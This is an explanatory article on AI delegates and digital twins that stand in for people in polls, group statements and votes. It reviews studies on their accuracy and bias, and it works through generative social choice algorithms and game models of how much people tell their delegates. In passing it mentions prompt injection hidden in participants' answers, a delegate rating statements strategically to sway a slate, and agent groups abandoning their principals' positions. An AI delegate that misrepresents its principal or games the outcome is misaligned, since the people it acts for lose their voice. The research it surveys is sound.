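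Dividing makes sense because no twin can reliably predict an answer that the person gives at random. But a twin can score 100% and still be wrong about some of the person's views. If someone has a settled view on every yes-or-no question but carelessly gives the opposite answer one time in ten, their answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always gave the settled view would match 90% of their answers, which is more than the 82% that the person manages. A twin that matched 82% would score 100% after the division, even though it had the wrong view on one question in ten.

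Digital twins can match a population's overall vote without predicting each person's vote correctly. Suppose six out of ten principals would vote yes. If the twins wrongly predict a no for three of these six and a yes for three of the other four, the result is still six to four. That would be accurate enough for a poll, but six of the ten delegates would have voted against their principals' wishes.

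Errors do not always cancel out. About 45% of the people in Toubia and colleagues' study supported more deportations, while 74% of their twins opposed them. About 45% of the people also refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it, compared with 4% of the twins. In the later study, Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answers differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation. They estimated that asking ten people would have been about as accurate as asking all the twins.

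Digital twins match poll averages best on questions that pollsters ask often. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that twins came within about two points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The paper was published by Verasight, a survey firm with a stake in the continued use of human respondents. If the pattern holds, twins would be least reliable on the obscure decisions that people most want to delegate.

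Twins can also reflect differences between people while getting their answers wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while fuller twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the fuller twins' answers show which person feels less in control. The researchers measured this ability by correlating the twins' answers with the humans' across people, separately for each outcome. The average correlation was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for the demographic ones, and lower for political outcomes.

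Correlations across one person's answers to many questions can be much higher, because people broadly agree on which statements are reasonable. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore reports the two kinds of correlation separately. A twin that always gave the average American's answer could score well on the within-person kind, but its answers would not distinguish its principal from anyone else.

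### Why detailed information sometimes fails to help

Park and colleagues found that two hours of interview made a large difference, but Peng and colleagues found that 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy. The results also differ on how closely twins follow the model's prior. The twins built from interviews and surveys gave the same answer as their own human on 73% of questions, and the same answer as a generic twin, which had no information about anyone, on 64%. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they imitated.

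This probably has more to do with how closely the information about each person was related to the questions than with better language models. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, so better models may explain part of it, but they also tried newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got no better results overall. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In the economic games, where this kind of information was scarcer, interviews and surveys did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29 with the full information and 0.27 with demographics alone.

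If this explanation is right, a delegate that will vote on drug laws should ask its principal about drugs rather than rely on a personality test. Accuracy measured on one subject also would not necessarily carry over to another. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), a later analysis of the *Twin-2K-500* twins, makes a similar point about its own results and adds that the language models may have seen the classic tasks in training.

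The more favourable results also need independent confirmation. Park and two of his colleagues co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

All these tests compare the twin's answers with what people told researchers, usually without time to look into the question. A twin that predicted Kellee Morris's first answer on Proposition 132 would have counted as accurate, even though she later changed her mind. The retest measures how much people's answers vary over two weeks in which nobody has given them new arguments, so it doesn't capture a change like hers either.

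### Whose twins are less accurate

In the Brazilian experiment, all six models predicted left-wing participants more accurately than centrists or conservatives, and college graduates more accurately than non-graduates. Three of the models were slightly better at predicting younger participants. Three models did better with women and two with men.

Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so a shortage of conservatives in the fine-tuning data cannot explain the political gap. The models' original training text may have contained less about conservative Brazilians. Conservatives may also have disagreed more among themselves, which would make predictions from demographics less accurate, or they may have answered less consistently. The Brazilian data cannot settle this, because the study's reliability measure compares two groups of participants rather than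 the same people at two times.

Park and colleagues could measure how consistently participants answered, because each participant answered twice. When predictions used only demographics, accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best and worst predicted ideological groups. Using interviews and surveys together reduced this gap to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently the groups answered on the retest. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

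The twins in Peng and colleagues' study had plenty of information too, but they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Pew Research Center, summarising research that includes its own experiments, says AI estimates of public opinion represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and that they also stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

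These gaps matter more for delegates than for researchers, who can correct a known bias in their estimates afterwards. If delegates misjudge one side's voters more often than the other's, they can reverse a close vote even when most of them are right. Longer interviews seem to narrow some of the gaps, but they take time, and Park and colleagues paid their participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys. Gudiño and colleagues point out that the data for building good twins is unevenly spread across the population. A principal who has written little and can't spare two hours for an interview would probably get something close to the demographic twin, which in Park and colleagues' study was hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer.

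## Generative social choice

The digital twins of Brazilian voters chose between proposals that someone had already written. Ordinary voting has the same limit, and the list may leave out the option people would like best. Coloradans can only vote yes or no on Proposition 132, which would make possessing any amount of fentanyl a felony. A voter with doubts like Kellee Morris's might prefer a felony charge that lets the judge order treatment instead, and many others might agree, but the ballot has no such option. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Brexit referendum, which offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union.

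Some online platforms let participants write the options. On Polis, which Taiwan and other countries have used in national policymaking, people submit statements and vote on each other's, and the platform highlights a few that capture the main viewpoints. But it can only highlight statements that participants wrote. Fish and colleagues instead treat every possible statement as a candidate. This requires writing new statements and estimating what people would think of them, and they use a language model for both.

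Generative social choice turns a collection of free-text opinions into a slate, a short list of k statements meant to represent the whole group. The statements may contradict each other, so people who disagree do not have to settle on wording vague enough for all of them. Other systems look for a single text that everyone can accept. Low and Duys's platform has delegates choose one, and *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes how to build one a few letters or a word at a time, treating each addition as a small public decision.

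### Predicting ratings and writing statements

The method sends the language model two kinds of query. A discriminative query takes one person and one statement and returns the rating the person would give it. A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in that group is as high as possible.

The number r sets how many people the statement has to appeal to. In a group of ten, r = 10 means choosing the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible, which tends to be bland. With r = 1, only one person has to love the statement. With r = 2, two people have to like it, even if the other eight hate it.

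Fish and colleagues first assume that the language model answers both queries perfectly, and prove that an algorithm using these queries produces a representative slate. They then test how close a real model's answers come to perfect. The proof will still hold for better models, but the tests have to be repeated for each new model.

### What makes a slate representative

The condition proved in "Generative Social Choice" comes from research on electing committees. Suppose n voters elect k committee members, and each marks the candidates they approve of. A group of n/k voters is large enough to deserve one seat. Under justified representation, if all members of such a group approve of the same candidate, at least one of them must approve of someone on the committee.

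Fish and colleagues use a stronger version for ratings, called balanced justified representation. A slate meets it if there is a way to assign every person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), that leaves no group with a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if there is some statement α and some rating level θ such that:

- the group has at least n/k members;
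- every member would rate α at θ or higher;
- every member rates their assigned statement below θ.

The condition is demanding because α can be any statement. A slate could fail because of one that nobody has written yet.

In another respect, the condition is modest. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to have a valid complaint, and all 20 must have ratings below θ for their assigned statements. If 20 people share a view and one of them gets a statement that expresses it well, the other 19 have no valid complaint. In a larger group that shares a view, at most 19 people can be left below θ.

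The condition also doesn't guarantee that a group large enough to deserve two statements will get two it likes. Fish and colleagues give an example with six people and a slate of four statements, where three people agree on several statements and so have a proportional claim to two places. A slate can include only one statement that any of the three approves of and still meet the condition, because it leaves just one of them dissatisfied. Proportional justified representation, a related condition, rules out such a slate. But neither condition implies the other, since only the balanced version requires each statement to represent an equal share of the people.

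### Ten people and five statements

The algorithm builds the slate one statement at a time. In each round, it makes a generative query about the people not yet assigned a statement, with r set to n/k, and adds the resulting statement to the slate. It then uses discriminative queries to find the n/k of those people who rate the statement highest, and assigns them to it.

Suppose ten people write down what Colorado should do about fentanyl, and the slate has room for five statements, so that each statement represents two people. Five people want possession to be a felony. A sixth wants it punished but worries that people will be afraid to call for help. Two want treatment instead of prison, and the other two want the police to pursue dealers and leave users alone. The table shows how they would rate five of the many possible statements, from 0 (doesn't capture my view at all) to 4 (captures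 it perfectly). All the numbers are invented.

| Statement | Persons 1–5 | Person 6 | Persons 7–8 | Persons 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession should be a felony | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Users need treatment, not prison | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Pursue dealers and leave users alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A felony, but judges may order treatment | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The state should do more about fentanyl | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

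The fourth statement has the highest average rating, 2.5. Choosing the slate by highest average could fill it with five rewordings of this statement. Persons 7 and 8 would then have a valid complaint, because there are two of them and they would both rate the treatment statement 4, but they rate everything on the slate 2.

The algorithm avoids this. In the first round, it picks the statement whose second-highest rating is greatest. The felony, treatment and dealer statements tie at 4, so it may pick any of them. Suppose it picks the felony statement and assigns persons 1 and 2 to it. That statement still scores 4 in the second round, and a slate may repeat a statement, so the algorithm can use it again for persons 3 and 4. It then assigns persons 7 and 8 to the treatment statement in the third round, and persons 9 and 10 to the dealer statement in the fourth.

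Persons 5 and 6 are left. With two people, the second-highest rating is the lower one, which is 2 for the felony statement and 3 for the version that lets judges order treatment. The algorithm therefore adds this compromise, even if neither of them had thought of it. Person 5 rates it 3, and everyone else rates the statement assigned to them 4. Only Person 5 could do better with another statement, and a complaint requires two people, so the slate is representative.

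The proof for any population follows the same steps. If a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement α at θ or higher, they are all still unassigned at the start of the first round in which the algorithm assigns one of them to a statement. The algorithm could therefore choose α in that round. The generative query maximizes the rating that at least n/k unassigned people would meet or exceed, so at least n/k of them must also rate the statement it returns at θ or higher. The algorithm assigns the people with the highest ratings, so everyone it assigns in that round rates their statement at θ or higher. At least one of them belongs to the group, so the group has no valid complaint.

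### How many people one query can cover

A generative query must include some text about each person it covers, so the amount of text a language model can read at once limits how many people a query can cover. Fish and colleagues prove that with 100 people and five statements, no algorithm can guarantee a representative slate if each generative query covers at most 16 people, no matter how many queries it makes.

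To see why, suppose that all 100 people love one statement, and that for every set of 16 people there is another statement that those 16 love and nobody else likes. A query about any 16 people can then return the statement that only they love. Five such statements satisfy at most 80 people. The other 20 are just enough for a valid complaint, since they would all have loved the popular statement, which no query returned.

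Fish and colleagues consider this example contrived because real opinions are more orderly. If statements can divide only a limited number of people in every possible way, the algorithm can query random samples instead of everyone. This limit is called the VC dimension, d. The required sample size grows in proportion to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where δ is the accepted risk of failure. It does not depend on the size of the population, so the same sample size would work for a big city or a whole country.

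The guarantee requires large samples, though. In one of the paper's examples, opinions vary along three dimensions and d is 4. With five statements and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people, and the proof multiplies this by an unspecified constant. At a few hundred tokens per person (a token is a word or part of a word), one query would contain millions of tokens. Smaller samples may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

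### The pilot surveys

Fish and colleagues have reported two pilots, each in a different version of their paper. Both used 100 US residents to produce a slate of five statements and another 100 to rate it.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | How far chatbots should personalise their answers | Abortion policy |
| Midpoint of the rating scale | "Somewhat" | "Well" |
| Main result | 75 said their statement captured their opinion "perfectly", 18 "mostly" | 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented |
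| Least satisfied | 7 said "somewhat" or less | 1 felt less than "well" represented |

In the November 2023 chatbot survey, participants answered four open questions, rated six example statements, and explained each rating. To predict someone's rating of a new statement, the researchers gave GPT-4 that person's answers and ratings, followed by the new statement. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it.

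They tested this by hiding one of the six ratings and predicting it from the rest. The predictions were usually within one point of the true rating but leaned towards the middle of the scale. Fish and colleagues point out that the algorithm uses only the order of the ratings, so pulling them all towards the middle in the same way makes no difference. It would matter if the model did this more for some people than for others, because the algorithm picks the people with the highest predicted ratings for each statement. It would tend to pass over someone whose short answers led to predictions closer to the middle.

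Writing statements was harder than predicting ratings. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a statement in a single prompt, the result depended on the prompt's wording and the order in which it listed the participants. The model also gave too little weight to r, and with large groups it produced bland statements meant to please everyone. The researchers therefore had it write several candidates for different subsets of people, such as one person and the five others whose views were closest, and used discriminative queries to pick the best one. Four of the five statements in the chatbot pilot came from such like-minded groups.

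Four of those five statements were about privacy or users' control over their data, and the fifth was about avoiding false information. When the researchers read the original answers, they found that 72 of the 100 participants had raised privacy or user control unprompted, so it was reasonable to give these themes four of the five places, even though this looks repetitive for a slate meant to show a range of views.

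To score the slate, Fish and colleagues assigned the second 100 people to the five statements, 20 to each, choosing the assignment that maximized the total rating. Nobody preferred another statement to their own. Each group of 20 clearly preferred its own statement to the others, which they take as a sign that the slate captures real differences of opinion. This is weak evidence, because they formed the groups using those same ratings.

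Abortion is a better test, because Americans disagree about it far more than about privacy. It is striking that 84 of 100 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented by just five statements. But a language model might also write a good slate from a single prompt, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the algorithm added. Unlike a single prompt, the algorithm comes with a proof, but the proof assumes perfect queries.

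The people who rated the slates were also not the people whose answers were given to the model. The pilots show that the slates suited the US public fairly well, much as a digital twin can match a poll, but not whether the algorithm assigned the original participants to statements they would have accepted.

### Imperfect queries and a word limit

The original proof fails if the query answers are even slightly wrong. The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), shows how much of the guarantee still holds when there are such errors. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on the slate's total length, so a reader can ask for 100 words and let the algorithm decide how to divide them among statements.

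Each person controls an equal share of the words, so larger groups get more space. In one of the tests, 41 people shared 164 words, or four words each, so a statement of 20 words needed five supporters. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, nine-tenths of the words must go to the majority's view. A slate with one sentence for each side might lead a reader to think that opinion was evenly split, even though it would give everyone a statement they liked.

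The new algorithm first searches for statements of various lengths that as many people as possible would give the top rating. Longer statements need more supporters. When a statement has enough supporters for its length, the algorithm adds it and removes those supporters. When it finds no more such statements, it moves down to the next rating and repeats the search.

Suppose no predicted rating is off by more than β points, and the generative query is perfect. Then no group large enough to complain has a statement that would raise all its members by more than 2β points over some common level. Errors count double because the model can underrate a good statement and overrate a bad one at the same time. In the fentanyl example, persons 7 and 8 would rate the treatment statement 4 and the dealer statement 2. With errors of one point, the model could predict 3 for both statements. The algorithm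 might then assign them the dealer statement, which they would rate two points lower than the treatment statement.

Faulty generative queries weaken the guarantee further. If the query finds statements with only 80% of the support of the best possible one, a group must be 25% larger for the guarantee to protect it. A group also needs to be larger if the model searches only among statements well below the word limit, as GPT-4o often did in their tests. If the query's estimates of how much people will like its statements are off by up to δ points, the possible loss grows from 2β to 2β + δ. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss than this from errors in ratings.

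This improves on a proof that assumes the model makes no errors, but β is the model's largest error for any person and statement, not the average. On a five-point scale like the one in the chatbot survey, the best and worst ratings are four points apart, so a largest error of two points, which allows a loss of four, would leave no guarantee. The predictions in that survey were usually within one point of the true rating, but a single larger error is enough to weaken the guarantee for everyone. In simulations with artificial opinions and random errors, the algorithms did much better than the worst case, so a slate can still be good when the guarantee is useless.

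Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE, which uses GPT-4o and needs only some text from each person. They tried it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on comments that 41 people made in a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They had GPT-4o predict how the reviewers and residents would rate the slates, using a different, more expensive prompt, because they could not ask them directly. The table shows the average predicted rating on a scale from 1 to 6.

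| Method | Birth control, balanced reviews | Birth control, imbalanced reviews | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Grouping similar people, one statement per group | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

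PROSE came first on all four sets, although on the obesity reviews its lead over two of the alternatives could be due to chance. It also did better than the version with five statements of any length, whose slates were two to three times as long. For each set, Boehmer and colleagues also checked how many of 100 statements generated by PROSE would give some group a valid complaint against the slates. The share ranged from 5% to 19% for PROSE's slates and from 13% to 68% for the others.

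These scores did not use human opinions of the slates. Boehmer and colleagues made the scoring prompt very different from the one inside PROSE, so that PROSE would not be evaluated by its own method, and found that the two prompts' predictions had a relatively low correlation. This makes the scoring more independent, but it also suggests that at least one prompt was inaccurate, since both were used to predict the same people's ratings and accurate predictions would agree.

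On the obesity reviews, GPT-4o scored higher when it knew only the topic than when it had read all 80 reviews, which is another reason for caution. It may have guessed the usual range of opinions well, or the scoring prompt may have favoured the kind of statement GPT-4o writes by default. Either way, a slate from the model's prior would look more representative than one based on what people wrote.

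### A predictor is not yet a delegate

The language model that Fish and colleagues describe as a proxy for the participant is not a delegate in the sense of an agent the participant controls. The organisers choose the model, write the prompts and run every query. A participant answers a survey once, and the model then predicts how they would rate other statements, possibly dozens that they will never see. Nobody shows them those predictions or asks whether the statement assigned to them is right. Of a delegate's four tasks, the method covers eliciting, predicting and aggregating but omits correction by the principal.

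This arrangement suits a summary of public opinion, where an error about one person does little harm. Boehmer and colleagues say their work should at most inform decisions, not automate them. They list biased predictions and prompt injection among the risks. Neither version of the algorithm has a defence against participants who hide instructions in their answers. Fish and colleagues suggest having people either rate the finished slate, as in their pilots, or propose and vote on statements in place of each generative query. The second option would make the result more legitimate but the process harder to scale.

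PROSE is slow even though a language model does all the work, taking between 31 and 65 minutes to produce a slate for at most 80 people. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the generative query. It proposes that a chatbot consult simulated members of the public before answering a contentious question, such as whether military service should be mandatory. The developers would simulate a random sample of perhaps 1,000 people from a population of millions. For each question, an algorithm would pick about ten whose answers represent the rest, and the chatbot would combine those answers into one.

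Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a small number of simulations can approximately represent the whole population, but how well they do so depends on how closely the simulations match the people they stand for. The experiments had no ratings from those people, so the researchers could only measure how well the chosen simulations represented the other simulations.

Personal delegates could answer the discriminative queries. Each person's delegate would rate the proposed statements, and the person could check and correct the ratings. The proof would still hold with the delegates' answers in place of the central model's predictions. But a delegate that answers for one person can also answer strategically. In the fentanyl example, person 5 was assigned the compromise, which they rated 3. If their delegate had rated every statement except the felony one at 0, the last round would have produced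 the felony statement for a third time. Person 5's rating of their assigned statement would have risen from 3 to 4, while person 6's would have fallen from 4 to 2.

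## Stand-ins for absent members of a group, and what people tell them

In generative social choice, a participant answers one survey and can then leave. Other ways of writing a group statement require people to come back and comment on drafts, and many won't. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could write those comments for an absent participant.

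Their setting comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A small group gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member writes an opinion. One language model writes candidate statements for the group, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winning statement. The members then write critiques, which the machine uses to produce a revised statement.

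In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran the process with 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while those revised after the critiques gave the minority more than its share. Someone who skips the critique step therefore gives up influence.

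### Judging a stand-in by the outcome

Jarrett and colleagues see two problems with judging a stand-in by comparing its critique with the one the person would have written. The comparison penalizes differences in spelling or style, which are harmless if the mediator writes the same statement anyway. It also gives too little weight to small differences in an early comment, which can grow over several rounds.

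They compare outcomes instead. A stand-in represents a person faithfully if the group reaches a result as good for its members as the one it would have reached with the person present. The gap between the two is

max L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)]).

ω is the final outcome with the real people, and ω′ is the outcome with stand-ins. Q gives each member's payoff from an outcome, E takes the average over chance, and L measures the difference. The maximum covers every decision procedure and payoff function considered, so a stand-in has to do well even in the least favourable case. The gap is zero for a perfect stand-in.

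This definition depends heavily on which procedures it covers. If a mediator ignores someone's critique, any stand-in for that person passes. Under majority voting, the ten digital twins in the earlier example would also pass as a group, although six of them voted against their principals' wishes. Adding a procedure in which one person has the deciding vote would expose the errors. The more procedures the test includes, the more closely a stand-in has to match what its principal would have done.

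*Generative AI voting* (2024) describes a related test with ordinary ballots. The researchers emulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that AI votes on behalf of people who abstain could restore a representative result. Proportional voting rules made the AI representation fairer, especially for voters who were likely to abstain.

### The critique experiment

Jarrett and colleagues used data from 1,662 runs of the consensus task, each with three to five people in the UK. Members saw the mediator's drafts but not each other's opinions or critiques. In a typical session, a group discussed three questions, so the data also included each person's writing on other topics.

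The researchers fine-tuned two language models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, to write critiques. Each model received the question, the person's own opinion on it, the draft statement, and what the same person had written about other questions. The researchers trained the models on 1,828 participants and tested them on 462 others, who had discussed different questions. Because each person had just written down their opinion on the issue, the stand-in only had to predict their reaction to the draft, not their position.

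One participant supported a tax on wealth above £10 million but worried that a severe tax would drive rich people out of the country. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model generated the same opinion in other words. The smaller fine-tuned model generated only agreement with the draft, and the larger model without fine-tuning generated doubts about having such a tax at all.

The researchers then had the mediator revise its drafts using the stand-ins' critiques. A separate model estimated how much the replaced people would agree with these new statements and with the ones based on their real critiques. Estimated agreement was little or no lower for the new statements when the stand-ins were fine-tuned, even if they replaced the whole group, but it was clearly lower when the stand-ins had no fine-tuning.

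Jarrett and colleagues also had a much larger language model compare the statements. When a stand-in replaced one member, it made little difference which model wrote the critique, and even the weakest scored at most 13% below the score for real critiques. When stand-ins replaced everyone, that gap grew to 30%. They think single replacements mattered less because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. If so, single replacements succeeded partly because the mediator would have ignored the real person too.

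People's opinions and critiques on other questions were far more useful than their demographics or a record of how strongly they agreed with other proposals. Adding demographics to the written material made almost no difference. This fits research on digital twins, where interviews predicted people's answers much better than demographics did.

No human rated any of these statements, though Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement would be the firmest test of a representative. They used only one mediator and measured payoffs only for the people the stand-ins replaced, whereas their definition covers many procedures and every member of the group. The work dates from 2023, so current models might well do better. They intended the stand-ins for simulations, as an inexpensive way to try out decision procedures before anyone uses them, and do not propose that stand-ins take over real decisions.

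### Replacing the whole discussion

Newer models have done worse at a harder task, in which agents hold the entire discussion. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used agents to replay 100 real discussions of a logic puzzle, with each agent starting from the answer one participant had given beforehand. Among the 45 discussions in which every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups. The agent figure was 96% with the model's reasoning mode switched on.

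When Shao disguised the puzzle so that the model was less likely to recognise it, 74% of the agent groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. Logic puzzles differ from political disputes, but a delegate that gives up its principal's position too easily would be a problem in either.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used a 2017 panel in which South Koreans spent three days discussing whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before the session and 59.2% after it. The researchers built 498 agents from respondents' survey records and had them discuss the question in groups of six. They did this with six language models, and each time the agents ended with a majority for halting construction.

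The agents were rough stand-ins, with only five facts about each person (age, sex, province, occupation and party), and their discussion was much shorter than the real one. When they could not see each other's comments, their final support differed by at most nine points, so much of the change in their positions did not depend on what the others said. That result is harder to attribute to the sparse profiles. Telling each agent its respondent's real first answer brought the final result closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents stayed on the side they were given.

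Writing one critique for a person who has just stated an opinion is therefore much better supported than sending a delegate to argue for someone from beginning to end.

### How much to tell a delegate

Jarrett and colleagues paid people to write down their opinions, but outside an experiment people decide for themselves how much to tell a delegate. According to *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, people value personalised services but are often reluctant to share the data these require, and an agent may infer things about its user that it was never told. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) likewise describes privacy as important when people decide whether to delegate everyday activities.

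Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this decision as a game between two people. Each person's view is a number θ on a line, and the model prior is another number, μ. The position that a delegate expresses is, on average,

λθ + (1 − λ)μ.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of information the person shares. At 0 the delegate expresses only the model prior, and at 1 it expresses exactly what the person thinks. Each further piece of information raises λ by no more than the one before, which fits the finding that 24 minutes of interview were nearly as useful as two hours. The burden of sharing, in effort or lost privacy, also grows as the person shares more. It would be infinite if they shared everything, so no delegate in this model is perfect.

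Suppose two members of a club set its monthly fee by averaging the changes they want. Ana wants to raise it by $2 and Ben wants to cut it by $1, so in person they would agree on a rise of 50 cents. Now suppose they send delegates built on a model whose default is no change, and λ is 0.5 for both. Each delegate asks for half the change its member wants, so Ana's asks for a rise of $1 and Ben's for a cut of 50 cents. The fee then rises by only 25 cents.

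Ben does better this way, since the result is $1.25 from what he wanted instead of $1.50, and Ana does worse by the same amount. Chen and colleagues measure each person's dissatisfaction by the square of this distance. The pair's total rises from 4.5 to 4.625. They prove that delegates can never bring this total below what the two would get in person, because the average of their true views already minimizes it.

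### Why opponents share more than allies

In the game, λ varies because Ana and Ben each choose how much to share, weighing the drawbacks of sharing against their dissatisfaction with the result. When Ben's delegate learns more about him, it pulls the fee further from what Ana wants. Her dissatisfaction grows with the square of that distance, so each extra cent adds more to it than the last, and she has more reason to inform her own delegate. Ben then has more reason to inform his.

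Carl, a third member, wants the fee to rise by $1. If Ana has to decide with him instead of with Ben, each of their delegates pushes the fee up, towards what the other member wants, so each member can save effort by relying on the other.

The table applies the functions from Chen and colleagues' simulations to these invented members. In these simulations, λ is the share of information revealed, and the penalty for revealing it is −ln(1 − λ). Neither person in a pair could do better by sharing more or less.

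| | Ana (+$2) and Ben (−$1) | Ana (+$2) and Carl (+$1) |
|---|---|---|
| λ for Ana | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| λ for the other member | 0.33 | 0 |
| Result in person | +$0.50 | +$1.50 |
| Result through delegates | +$0.50 | +$0.63 |

Ana and Ben's rivalry brings the fee back to exactly what they would have agreed on in person. Carl tells his delegate nothing, and the fee ends up 87 cents below the average of what he and Ana want. This suits him because the fee is only 37 cents below his own preference, whereas in person it would have been 50 cents away.

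Carl would say nothing even if sharing were easier. If sharing took almost no effort, Ana would tell her delegate nearly everything, and the result would approach a rise of $1, which is exactly what Carl wants. His silence has the same effect as falsely claiming to want no change.

Who counts as an opponent depends on the model's default. If the default were a rise of $1.50, Ana and Carl would be on opposite sides of it, although their views had not changed. Both would be close enough to it that neither would bother to tell their delegate anything, and the result would be right only by luck. The company that trains the model therefore affects both what an uninformed delegate says and who has a reason to inform theirs.

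The game builds on the single-user model in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023). In that model, people with common tastes accept the AI's default output, and those with more unusual tastes share more about themselves. Chen and colleagues find the same pattern in pairs, where the person whose views are further from the prior always shares at least as much as the other in order to be represented.

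Despite these distortions, delegates can still be worthwhile if taking part in person is burdensome enough. For Ana and Ben, delegates reduce the pair's total loss when the burden of attending exceeds about 0.75 for each person, measured on the same scale as the squared distances. For Ana and Carl, who agree more, the threshold is higher, at about 1.25.

Chen and colleagues did not test the game on people, and the game rests on several strong assumptions. Each person acts as if they knew the other's views and the model prior, which few chatbot users would know. They can withhold information but not lie, although Ana could get her delegate to ask for $2 at λ = 0.5 by telling it that she wanted $4. Both people use the same system, whereas in practice the person with the better delegate would move the result toward their own view. In a very large group, one person's information would hardly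 move the average, so even opponents would have little reason to share.

### Instructions or past choices

People who are willing to inform a delegate can describe what they want or let it learn from their choices. Economists call these stated preferences and revealed preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 267 US adults.

Participants first chose between two lotteries 13 times. One pair might offer a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $40 (invented amounts). Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Ellis and Huang gave each participant's 13 choices to one agent and the instructions to another, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, and had both agents predict that participant's choices in 13 new pairs. The agents' choices could determine the participants' bonuses, so people had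 a reason to write good instructions.

The agent that learned from a person's past choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent given written instructions and 65% for an agent with no information about the person. Two past choices were as useful as the written instructions, as long as the choices were not easy ones. When one lottery is obviously better, nearly everyone picks it, so the agent learns little about the person.

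The instructions people wrote did worse mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions from each person's 13 choices, an agent given those instructions was right 73% of the time, about as often as the agent given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own.

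The difference was largest for people whose choices don't fit the standard economic theory of risk. Many people, for instance, prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40. But when both chances are divided by four, they prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Under the standard theory, their preference should stay the same. People who choose this way may find it hard to write a rule that covers their own behaviour, but their choices still show the pattern.

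Past choices produced the more accurate agent for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of the agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which Ellis and Huang could not distinguish from guessing. This casts some doubt on the last step of the food charity study, where participants chose which of two models would vote for them.

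When agents received both kinds of information and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two people who gave their delegates the same information could therefore get different votes if they had chosen models from different companies.

Political choices are harder to learn from than choices between lotteries. A few numbers describe a lottery completely, and the new pairs closely resembled the old ones, but a voter may never have faced a question like Proposition 132. Past choices also cannot show that someone has just changed their mind. Kellee Morris could have told a delegate about her new doubts in one sentence, but her earlier votes would not have revealed them. Ellis and Huang point out that when people's choices differ from their stated wishes, for example because they give in to short-term temptation, it may be unclear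 which an agent should follow.

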